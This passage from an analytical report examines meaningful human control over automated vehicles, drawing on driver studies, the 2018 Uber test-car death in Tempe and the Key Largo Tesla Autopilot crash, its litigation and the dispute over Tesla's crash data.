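| How the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
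|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |

Drivers never felt unsafe when the car did what they wanted, but they also felt safe in 13 of the 50 passages in which it didn't. One driver said that the car sometimes slowed too late for stop signs, but that they just braked and had never felt unsafe. Feeling safe in such cases is evidence that drivers are confident they can take over, not that the car meets the tracking requirement.

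The 2025 analysis, by contrast, found no passage in which a feature malfunctioned and the driver still viewed it positively. The difference probably arises because the two analyses used different tests, since a car can disappoint its driver while still behaving as Tesla describes. Both analyses count passages in conversations, so neither measures how often the cars failed on the road.

### Whether the drivers met the tracing condition

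For tracing, Suryana and colleagues followed Tesla's instructions both in treating the driver as the responsible person and in setting their criteria. To meet these criteria, drivers had to be able to correct the car, accept responsibility for it, and know that they must stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel.

Thirty-nine participants mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned using one. Nineteen explicitly accepted that they had to maintain control and responsibility, including one who expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. These figures count only the participants who raised each subject, so the other 80 didn't necessarily disagree.

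Drivers generally watched FSD Beta closely because they expected mistakes, but relaxed when Autopilot was driving on a quiet or familiar highway. One driver rested their hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever a prompt appeared. Another looked at the scenery for longer than they could have while driving manually. But some participants said automation left them free to check their mirrors and look further ahead. Still, the general pattern is worrying because drivers supervised the system that seemed more reliable less closely.

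Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies the requirements of meaningful human control. Their evidence supports this better for tracking than for tracing, because the tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who might be an engineer at Tesla, and they interviewed no engineers. Their criteria are also too easy to meet in one respect. A driver can know the rule about keeping both hands on the wheel without knowing that the car may miss debris, and the tracing condition requires knowledge of such limitations.

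Self-report is especially weak evidence about attention, because people whose minds have wandered may not notice or remember it. Participants also had a reason to present themselves as careful drivers. Members of Tesla groups are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than ordinary owners, and Tesla had screened the beta users for safe driving. These biases make the participants' admissions of inattention more credible than their claims that they stayed attentive. The researchers recommend comparing future interviews with data from the vehicles.

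### Two ways to share a steering wheel

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured drivers' behaviour and feelings together in a driving simulator. The 24 participants were students and researchers from Delft, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel, but had no pedals. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road, and participants repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to pass slower traffic.

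In every automated run, the automation steered along a prerecorded path that led the car into a motorcyclist, and it gave no warning. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and that they should intervene when it behaved unsafely.

In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation steer at the same time. The driver feels the automation's steering as a force on the wheel and can follow or resist it. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stopped steering as soon as the driver's turning force passed a small threshold of 0.2 newton-metres, and gradually resumed once the force had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. Each participant drove once manually and four times in each automated mode, with the automated runs in random order.

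The researchers recorded how quickly participants reacted, how hard they steered, how strongly they and the automation pushed against each other, and how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. They also measured the smoothness of the drive and the number of takeovers. After each automated run, participants rated seven statements about sufficient control, mutual understanding, cooperation, responsibility, safety and trust on a scale from 1 to 10.

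| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer |
| Strongest steering force | Lower |
| Takeovers | More |
| Feelings of control, cooperation and understanding the car | Stronger, in an exploratory analysis |
| Feeling understood by the car | No clear difference |
| Feeling responsible | No clear difference |

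The comparison favours shared control, but part of that advantage may come from how the researchers defined the measures. In traded control, a reaction began when the driver's force disengaged the automation. In shared control, it began when the driver and the automation pushed in opposite directions, so a participant who was only holding the wheel firmly could count as having reacted. The same problem affects the number of takeovers but not the longer time to collision, which is therefore better evidence that shared control helped, although its statistical support is weaker (p = 0.03).

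### Where behaviour and felt control diverged

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between particular behaviours and ratings. They confirmed one of them, which was that the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

George and colleagues expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of sufficient control (p = 0.014). Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent. The researchers doubt this, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. But their statistical model already adjusts for the mode, so complacency could still explain the differences within each mode. They suggest instead that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which makes people feel they have done more.

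The result may also be due to chance. A standard correction for 15 tests would require a p-value of about 0.003. The link between steering conflict and feeling understood meets that threshold, but this result does not. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is a good reason not to use how much control drivers feel as a measure of how much they have, but it isn't an established fact about drivers.

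Low resistance in the steering wheel led people to rate the automation as understanding them, even though it followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone. A manufacturer could therefore improve this rating by adjusting the steering, without making the car respond to the driver's reasons.

Participants felt responsible in both modes, although they couldn't brake and the automation failed without warning. Being told they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel that way. People may therefore accept a duty without noticing that they lack the ability Flemisch and colleagues' rule requires.

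In the dissertation that brings these studies together, Suryana concludes that vehicle data are necessary but not sufficient for evaluating meaningful human control. Data from particular moments, such as a struggle over the wheel, can provide evidence about tracking, but behaviour alone cannot establish tracing. One of the dissertation's propositions is that nobody will ever hear "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

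### Scoring a manoeuvre against several people's reasons

Interviews and simulator ratings cover only the driver's side of tracking. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose a way to include other people by scoring each path that a car could take. The method has six steps:

1. List the people whose reasons matter and the reasons each of them has.
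2. For each reason, write a function that gives a score from 0 to 1 at every moment of the manoeuvre.
3. Average each score over the whole manoeuvre.
4. Combine each person's reasons, using weights that add up to 1.
5. Combine the people's scores, using a second set of weights that add up to 1.
6. Multiply the result by a "balance" factor, which is 1 when the people have equal weights and 0 when anyone has no weight.

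If each person has one reason, the score of a path T is

S(T) = B × [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)],

where F is a person's average score, w is that person's weight and B is the balance factor.

In one example, a car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit. The opposite lane is empty, but overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough space and doesn't want a car following for long. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

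The policymaker's score falls as the car moves further across the centre line, reaching e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, at one metre over. The driver's score stays at 1 until the driver's patience runs out, then falls with time, reaching e^(−2), or about 0.14, ten seconds later. The cyclist's score falls both when the car is too close and when it follows for too long.

With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest. Suryana and colleagues give the scores in a chart. The averages used here to show the arithmetic are invented, and the last two columns leave out the balance factor.

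| Manoeuvre | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake with a small gap | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Staying behind does badly under equal weights because it displeases two of the three people, and it is the best option only when the policymaker's weight is very large. In the published simulation, too, staying behind is best when the policymaker is strongly preferred, while a preference for the cyclist favours the large gap.

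The balance factor is supposed to prevent anyone from being ignored, but it depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every manoeuvre. With the unequal weights in the table it is about 0.046, which reduces the two scores to 0.041 and 0.043, and staying behind still scores higher. The factor can penalise a lopsided set of weights, but it can't change which manoeuvre scores highest under that set, except by reducing every score to zero. The published example also seems to contain an error. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it reports a factor of 0.487, but the printed formula gives about 0.40. Leaving out one of the divisions produces the reported figure.

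The preference for a small gap depends heavily on the chosen functions. A car that is one metre too close lowers the cyclist's score exactly as much as one extra second of following, but few cyclists would consider the two equally bad. Averaging over time also hides brief dangers. If a manoeuvre lasts 20 seconds and the cyclist's score drops to zero for half a second, the average falls by at most 0.025.

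Experts seem to favor different priorities. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists, 12 from academia and six from industry, about a similar case in which a commuter was due at a meeting. The specialists consistently put safety first and were willing to bend the overtaking rule in some circumstances. A vehicle that passes with a small gap breaks the rule without giving the cyclist the space that would justify breaking it.

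Suryana and colleagues say that their method exposes such conflicts and does not endorse breaking the law. Exposing the conflicts is the method's main value. The formula can't determine how much a cyclist's comfort should count, but a manufacturer using it has to write down a number, which an auditor can then challenge.

### Overtrust, mode confusion and takeover

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. The participants agreed that many drivers trust Level 2 systems too much and that some don't know which mode their car is in. They said that manufacturers often overstate what their systems can do and that driving tests still concentrate on ordinary vehicle control. They also worried that cars lack adequate backup for a driver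 who fails to respond.

The workshop findings are expert opinion and don't measure how common these problems are. The workshop opened with a presentation on meaningful human control, and the groups then discussed where such control was lacking, so they could be expected to find gaps. The Tesla interviews support the concern about overtrust but are weaker evidence on mode confusion, because a driver who can explain the difference between two modes in an interview may still fail to notice a change of mode on the road.

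The participants also considered it unrealistic and potentially dangerous to expect a Level 3 driver to intervene when necessary. A Level 3 driver must be ready to take over when asked, but Calvert and Zgonnikov describe this driver as having to stay vigilant at all times, which is a Level 2 requirement. The participants' objection still applies if a request to take over leaves too little time, but neither the workshop nor the simulator study tested such requests.

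### Whether training, monitoring or design could close the gaps

Suryana and colleagues recommend better training, stronger checks on attention and clearer interfaces. They did not test these measures, but their interviews give some indication of what each could achieve.

More training in the basic rules would probably do little, since many drivers knew that they should stay alert but relaxed anyway. Training about specific conditions that the automation handles poorly, such as debris, glare and faded lane markings, seems more promising because it would give drivers the knowledge that tracing requires. It would have to continue after the driving test, because software updates can change how a car behaves. The workshop participants suggested regular reassessment and practice in simulators.

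Driver monitoring addresses attention more directly. A driver can easily satisfy a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel by resting a hand on it, so Suryana and colleagues call for several kinds of check, with stricter reminders on highways, where drivers relax most. A system that tracked gaze could detect a driver looking at the scenery, but not whether a driver looking at the road was thinking about it or knew what the car might fail to detect.

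Interface design has the best experimental support, though that support comes from one small simulator study. In that study, shared control kept participants involved and gave them more time before a collision. Displays may also help. Some Tesla drivers liked comparing the objects on the car's screen with what they could see, which is a practical way to learn what the car fails to detect. But one said the display gave them confidence, which may be a drawback because overconfidence is part of the problem.

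Even an attentive, well-informed driver needs enough time and a workable way to intervene. Suryana and colleagues cite a study by Paula and colleagues in which 78% of drivers could not override phantom braking.

Suryana proposes in the dissertation that the only way to keep people feeling responsible is to make sure they always see the situation as potentially hazardous. The proposal fits the contrast between FSD Beta and Autopilot, but it would be an odd design goal, because a car that needed frequent correction might keep its driver alert but also cause more crashes. George and colleagues warn that increasing the need for intervention may conflict with safety.

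The other option is to ask less of the driver. The workshop participants wanted vehicles that remain safe when a human fails to respond. Safety would then depend less on a bored driver's reaction time, and more responsibility would fall on the engineers who design the backup and decide that it is good enough. The interview and simulator studies did not examine whether those engineers understand the system's weaknesses and accept that responsibility, so they do not show whether someone other than the driver already meets the tracing condition.

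## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. Investigators later reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash to fractions of a second, and found that Vasquez was not watching the road for about five of them.

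Most of what is known about the crash comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents to find their causes, not to assign fault or legal liability.

Uber's system could drive a mapped route by itself, and the NTSB says it was intended to operate at Level 4. Level 3, the classification given in Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, fits the case poorly because a Level 3 fallback user need not watch the road. Uber required Vasquez to watch the road constantly and to intervene in emergencies. Her duties resembled those of a Level 2 driver, except that she had three weeks of training and was paid for the work.

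### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console | Cabin camera |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | Uber's log (radar) |
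| 5.2 | Unknown object, expected to stay still | Uber's log (lidar) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, expected to stay still | Uber's log (lidar) |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the lane to the left | Uber's log (lidar) |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Uber's log (lidar) |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, expected to stay still | Uber's log (lidar) |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the lane to the left | Uber's log (lidar) |
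| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | Uber's log (lidar) |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second braking delay begins | Uber's log (lidar) |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up | Cabin camera |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Uber's log |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system | Uber's log |
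| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Uber's log |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its class and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and predicted that they would stay where they were. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept predicting that she would either stand still or move along the next lane.

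Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for jaywalking. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only from their observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the safety driver had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

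After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it was programmed only to sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though braking hard might have saved a life by lowering the speed of the collision.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would not have helped Herzberg much. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 0.71 g would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph, but with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have been 30 to 35 mph. The car did slow somewhat before the impact, but mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

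The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the simulated braking began. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

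### What the safety driver was doing

The cabin camera recorded where Vasquez was looking. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The camera did not show what Vasquez was looking at. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account was playing a television programme from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she first said that she had been monitoring Uber's tablet and that neither of her phones was in use. But the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes and that it had displayed nothing that needed a response. Her lawyers later said that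 she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023).

The NTSB concluded that the operator was watching her personal phone, which it believed she had put in the console. The video shows her placing a phone there before the drive. This explanation is probably better than the alternative, that she was reading work messages, but the difference matters morally. Reading work messages would still have been dangerous, but Uber would have contributed more directly to the distraction.

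An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Herzberg was in a normal driver's field of view once the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. In tests, police found that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in time if the driver reacted within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

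Visibility was harder to establish. The released dashcam video made the road look almost black, but investigators who visited at the same time of night found it much better lit. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but does not show how soon a driver at 44 mph would have noticed her.

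### Which human reasons the car failed to track

The most important reason for the car to brake was that a person was about to die. Herzberg was breaking an Arizona law that required pedestrians outside a crosswalk to give way, and the NTSB thinks methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement, but neither fact weakened the reason to brake. Arizona law also required drivers to take due care not to hit any pedestrian on any road.

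The car did respond to other people's reasons. It followed the route that Uber's staff had chosen, and it delayed braking because the engineers wanted to avoid unnecessary hard braking. But this also delayed braking that was needed.

This crash provides stronger evidence of a tracking failure than a single crash usually does, because the NTSB describes the rules the software followed. Those rules would have endangered anyone who crossed outside a crosswalk and whom the software could not classify consistently. They were still in place after Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

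Even if tracking applies to the people, vehicle and road together, as Uber could argue, the combined system also failed the condition, because it depended on drivers' attention that Uber had evidence it could not count on. An alert safety driver could have supplied the response that the software lacked, but Uber can rely on that argument only if it had good reason to expect its drivers to stay alert. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban. It found them through camera footage that it seldom reviewed, usually after someone had reported a problem, so the true number may have been higher.

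Uber could also have met the condition by testing on easier roads. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it stayed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a speed limit of 25 mph. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on, eliminated the delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed.

### Who had the knowledge and the power

Four groups might have included someone who met the tracing condition. To prevent a death, that person would also have needed some power to act.

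| Who | What they knew | What they could do | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The phone ban, the route and the system's limits as taught in training | Brake or steer at any time | Attention, and any warning before the last 0.2 seconds |
| Engineers | How the software predicted paths and delayed braking | Change the software or add an earlier warning | Evidence that they accepted responsibility for the result on the road |
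| Managers | That drivers had used phones, and that only one person now sat in each car | Check the footage, restore the second person or restrict the routes | Safety expertise and a plan assigning responsibility |
| State officials | Very little about Uber's methods | Require an application or suspend testing | Information they had not asked for |

Vasquez comes closer to meeting the condition than many ordinary drivers would. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor. Her training covered jaywalkers, whom she and her colleagues said they encountered routinely. It also covered the system's limitations, though the report does not specify whether this included the braking delay. She had authority over the car throughout, but her ability to use it was less certain because people are poor at monitoring automation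 that rarely fails.

The engineers understood the software best. They had made the safety driver the main protection in an emergency, much as the engineers in the earlier truck example did. The NTSB does not report what the engineers believed about their responsibility, so it would be unfair to conclude that they felt none.

The managers had the best combination of knowledge and power. In autumn 2017 they reduced the crew from two people to one, which allowed Uber to run more test cars. A new tablet had made it easier to note unusual events, which had been the second person's job, but the remaining driver now had to do both jobs and had no colleague to notice if they were using a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two-person crews. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety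 manager but had no experience in safety management.

The managers were therefore in a position to understand the danger, even if they failed to recognise it. Responsibility can trace back to an omission, as with the pilot who could have checked the cockpit system but didn't, so on that reading there is no gap in culpability. But the NTSB identifies nobody who both understood the danger and saw preventing it as their job, so the preventive part of the tracing condition probably failed.

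Arizona's officials had the power to stop Uber's testing but did not know how Uber supervised its drivers, largely by choice. An executive order issued 17 days before the crash required companies to submit a statement about basic safety conditions only if they tested with nobody in the car. Uber always had someone in the car, so it submitted nothing. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, which shows that the state could have acted earlier had it asked about this supervision.

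### From the crash to the sentence

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Meyer (2019). The police investigation focused on the driver. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and said Vasquez had been streaming a television show.

The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, had previously worked with Uber and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would have seen, because the video probably misrepresented the conditions.

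The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office did not explain its decision further. The decision may have been legally correct, since a company can be badly run without committing a crime. But without reasons, the public cannot tell whether the prosecutors thought that Uber had behaved reasonably, that the evidence was too weak or that Arizona law had no suitable offence. This is what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a public accountability gap. The letter also came eight months before the NTSB's final report on Uber's safety culture, and it covered only the corporation, not individual managers or engineers.

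In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. That year, Uber announced that it would sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

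### Whether the driver took the company's blame

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", according to Newsday. This is the core of a strong case against her. She knew that Uber banned phones and dismissed people for using them. She was not tired, and there was no sign that drugs or alcohol had impaired her. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a reliable system less carefully. But the programme began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the drive had not yet made her inattentive. If she intended to watch it, responsibility traces back to that choice, much as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink.

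Her lawyer argued that Uber had failed to take necessary steps and that, with only one employee in the car, the crash was "not a question of if but when". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) makes this argument more generally. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from those who designed and managed it. Elish developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where the operators made mistakes but had confusing information and controls.

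Elish expects moral crumple zones to form quickly after a widely publicised accident, and the Tempe case fits this pattern. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. When prosecutors charged her, Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety advocates criticised the case for leaving out her employer and the car's designers.

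Elish's concept does not fit Vasquez perfectly, because it describes a person who had limited control over the automated system, and Vasquez had complete control over whether to look at a phone. She did not need better information or a clearer display to know that this was dangerous. She was justly blamed for her own conduct, but no one else was held criminally responsible. Her guilt does not absolve Uber, because its decision to rely on one unsupervised employee would have been reckless, or at least careless, even if she had looked up in time.

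Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise automation and then naming the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can predict that some of its drivers will stop paying attention while each driver remains able to put the phone away. Still, the choice of a main cause affects how people read the report. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. These failings put every driver and pedestrian on the test routes at risk, so preventing them would have done more good than replacing one driver.

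### What only Uber's data could show

Without Uber's data, the evidence would have pointed almost entirely at Vasquez. The Volvo's own recorders covered 8 to 15 seconds around the impact and stored mostly speed, movement and seat-belt data. The module that records the car's collision-avoidance systems stored nothing because those systems were off. Together with the streaming records and the visibility tests, these data would have shown that a distracted driver reacted too late, but not that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her.

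Uber gave investigators a summary of the relevant events, the tablet's data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The NTSB used these to build its timeline of classifications and predicted paths. Uber also described the braking delay and gave its reasons for it. The logged speeds agreed with Volvo's data, but investigators had no second source for how the software had classified Herzberg.

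Uber also helped interpret the evidence. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the system: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior adviser from Volvo. Including the manufacturers is a sensible way to obtain expertise that only they have, but it makes the investigators depend on a company whose conduct they are examining. For example, Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the newer version would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The NTSB does not describe any independent test of that result.

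The shared data also contained much more about the car than about the people who designed its behaviour. Investigators could time the start of the braking delay to a tenth of a second, but their final report does not name anyone who approved the delay.

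## The Key Largo crash and the data Tesla held

A privately owned Tesla Model S killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Uber had given investigators the data from its test car after the Tempe crash, but Benavides Leon's family had to sue for the equivalent data, and Tesla said for more than a year that it did not have it. A self-described hacker then recovered the data from the car's computer and found that Tesla had received a copy within moments of the crash.

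### What the driver and the car did

George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, about 100 miles away, with Autopilot on. He was on the phone to an airline to book a flight, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. On Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph by itself, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it and drove through a stop sign at a T-junction. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who survived with severe injuries.

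Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida summarised the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Pressing the accelerator overrode the 45 mph limit but left Autopilot steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, a visual alert warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. As he reached for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and its emergency braking did not activate. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed another visual alert while McGee was looking at the floor.

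The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, never firmly concluded that the braking system should have activated. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that no car in 2019 would have braked for an obstacle off the road and outside its lane. If so, the system worked as designed, as it did in the 2016 truck crash.

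In Key Largo the car detected a person and the end of the road, whereas in the 2016 crash the sensors missed the trailer. Yet the software in the Key Largo car did not issue a warning or stop the car. McGee's foot on the accelerator was a near reason to keep going, and Tesla can fairly say that designers should hesitate before letting a car override it, which explains why the car did not brake but not why it sounded no warning.

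McGee's own conduct was very bad. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. He had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he had owned the car. A strikeout disables Autopilot after the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention, but McGee could clear it by shifting into Park and back into Drive, and he often did. He had received one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash and was one warning chime away from another.

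### How the jury divided the blame

The victims' side settled with McGee separately and took Tesla to trial. In June 2025 Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but she let a jury hear those of defective design and failure to warn. She ruled that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

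The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road like this one. The owner's manual reserved Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still turn it on there. They also argued that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Their expert Mary Cummings thought that changes Tesla made in a 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day and so prevented the crash. Tesla called such opinions speculation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers without it have run the same stop sign.

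On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) put the compensatory damages at $129 million. Of that, $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of each award.

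| Damages | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive, against Tesla only | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay the other 67%. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed from the start about how much Tesla owed. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla said a pre-trial agreement limited the total to $172 million, while the plaintiffs said the limit depended on all the compensatory damages, not just Tesla's share.

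Tesla then asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. It also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so punishing manufacturers for what those few drivers do would lead to more deaths. Bloom refused in a decision made public in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal.

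Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the American site Electrek. They asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. A Florida senator had proposed a law to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems, but the bill died in committee in March 2026.

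### How the crash data went missing and came back

The record at issue was a "snapshot", a package of files that a Tesla's Autopilot computer compiles after a crash. Tesla can use it to make an augmented video, with labels and lines showing what the car detected and its planned path. This account draws on the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) and on Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

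1. Immediately after the crash, the car compressed the snapshot and uploaded it. Tesla's servers sent back an automatic confirmation, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.
2. About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the car's media unit and Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, in a meeting that a Tesla lawyer had arranged. A technician copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and told him it was corrupted.
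3. In May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla supplied footage from the forward camera and some log data, but said that the car had never sent a snapshot.
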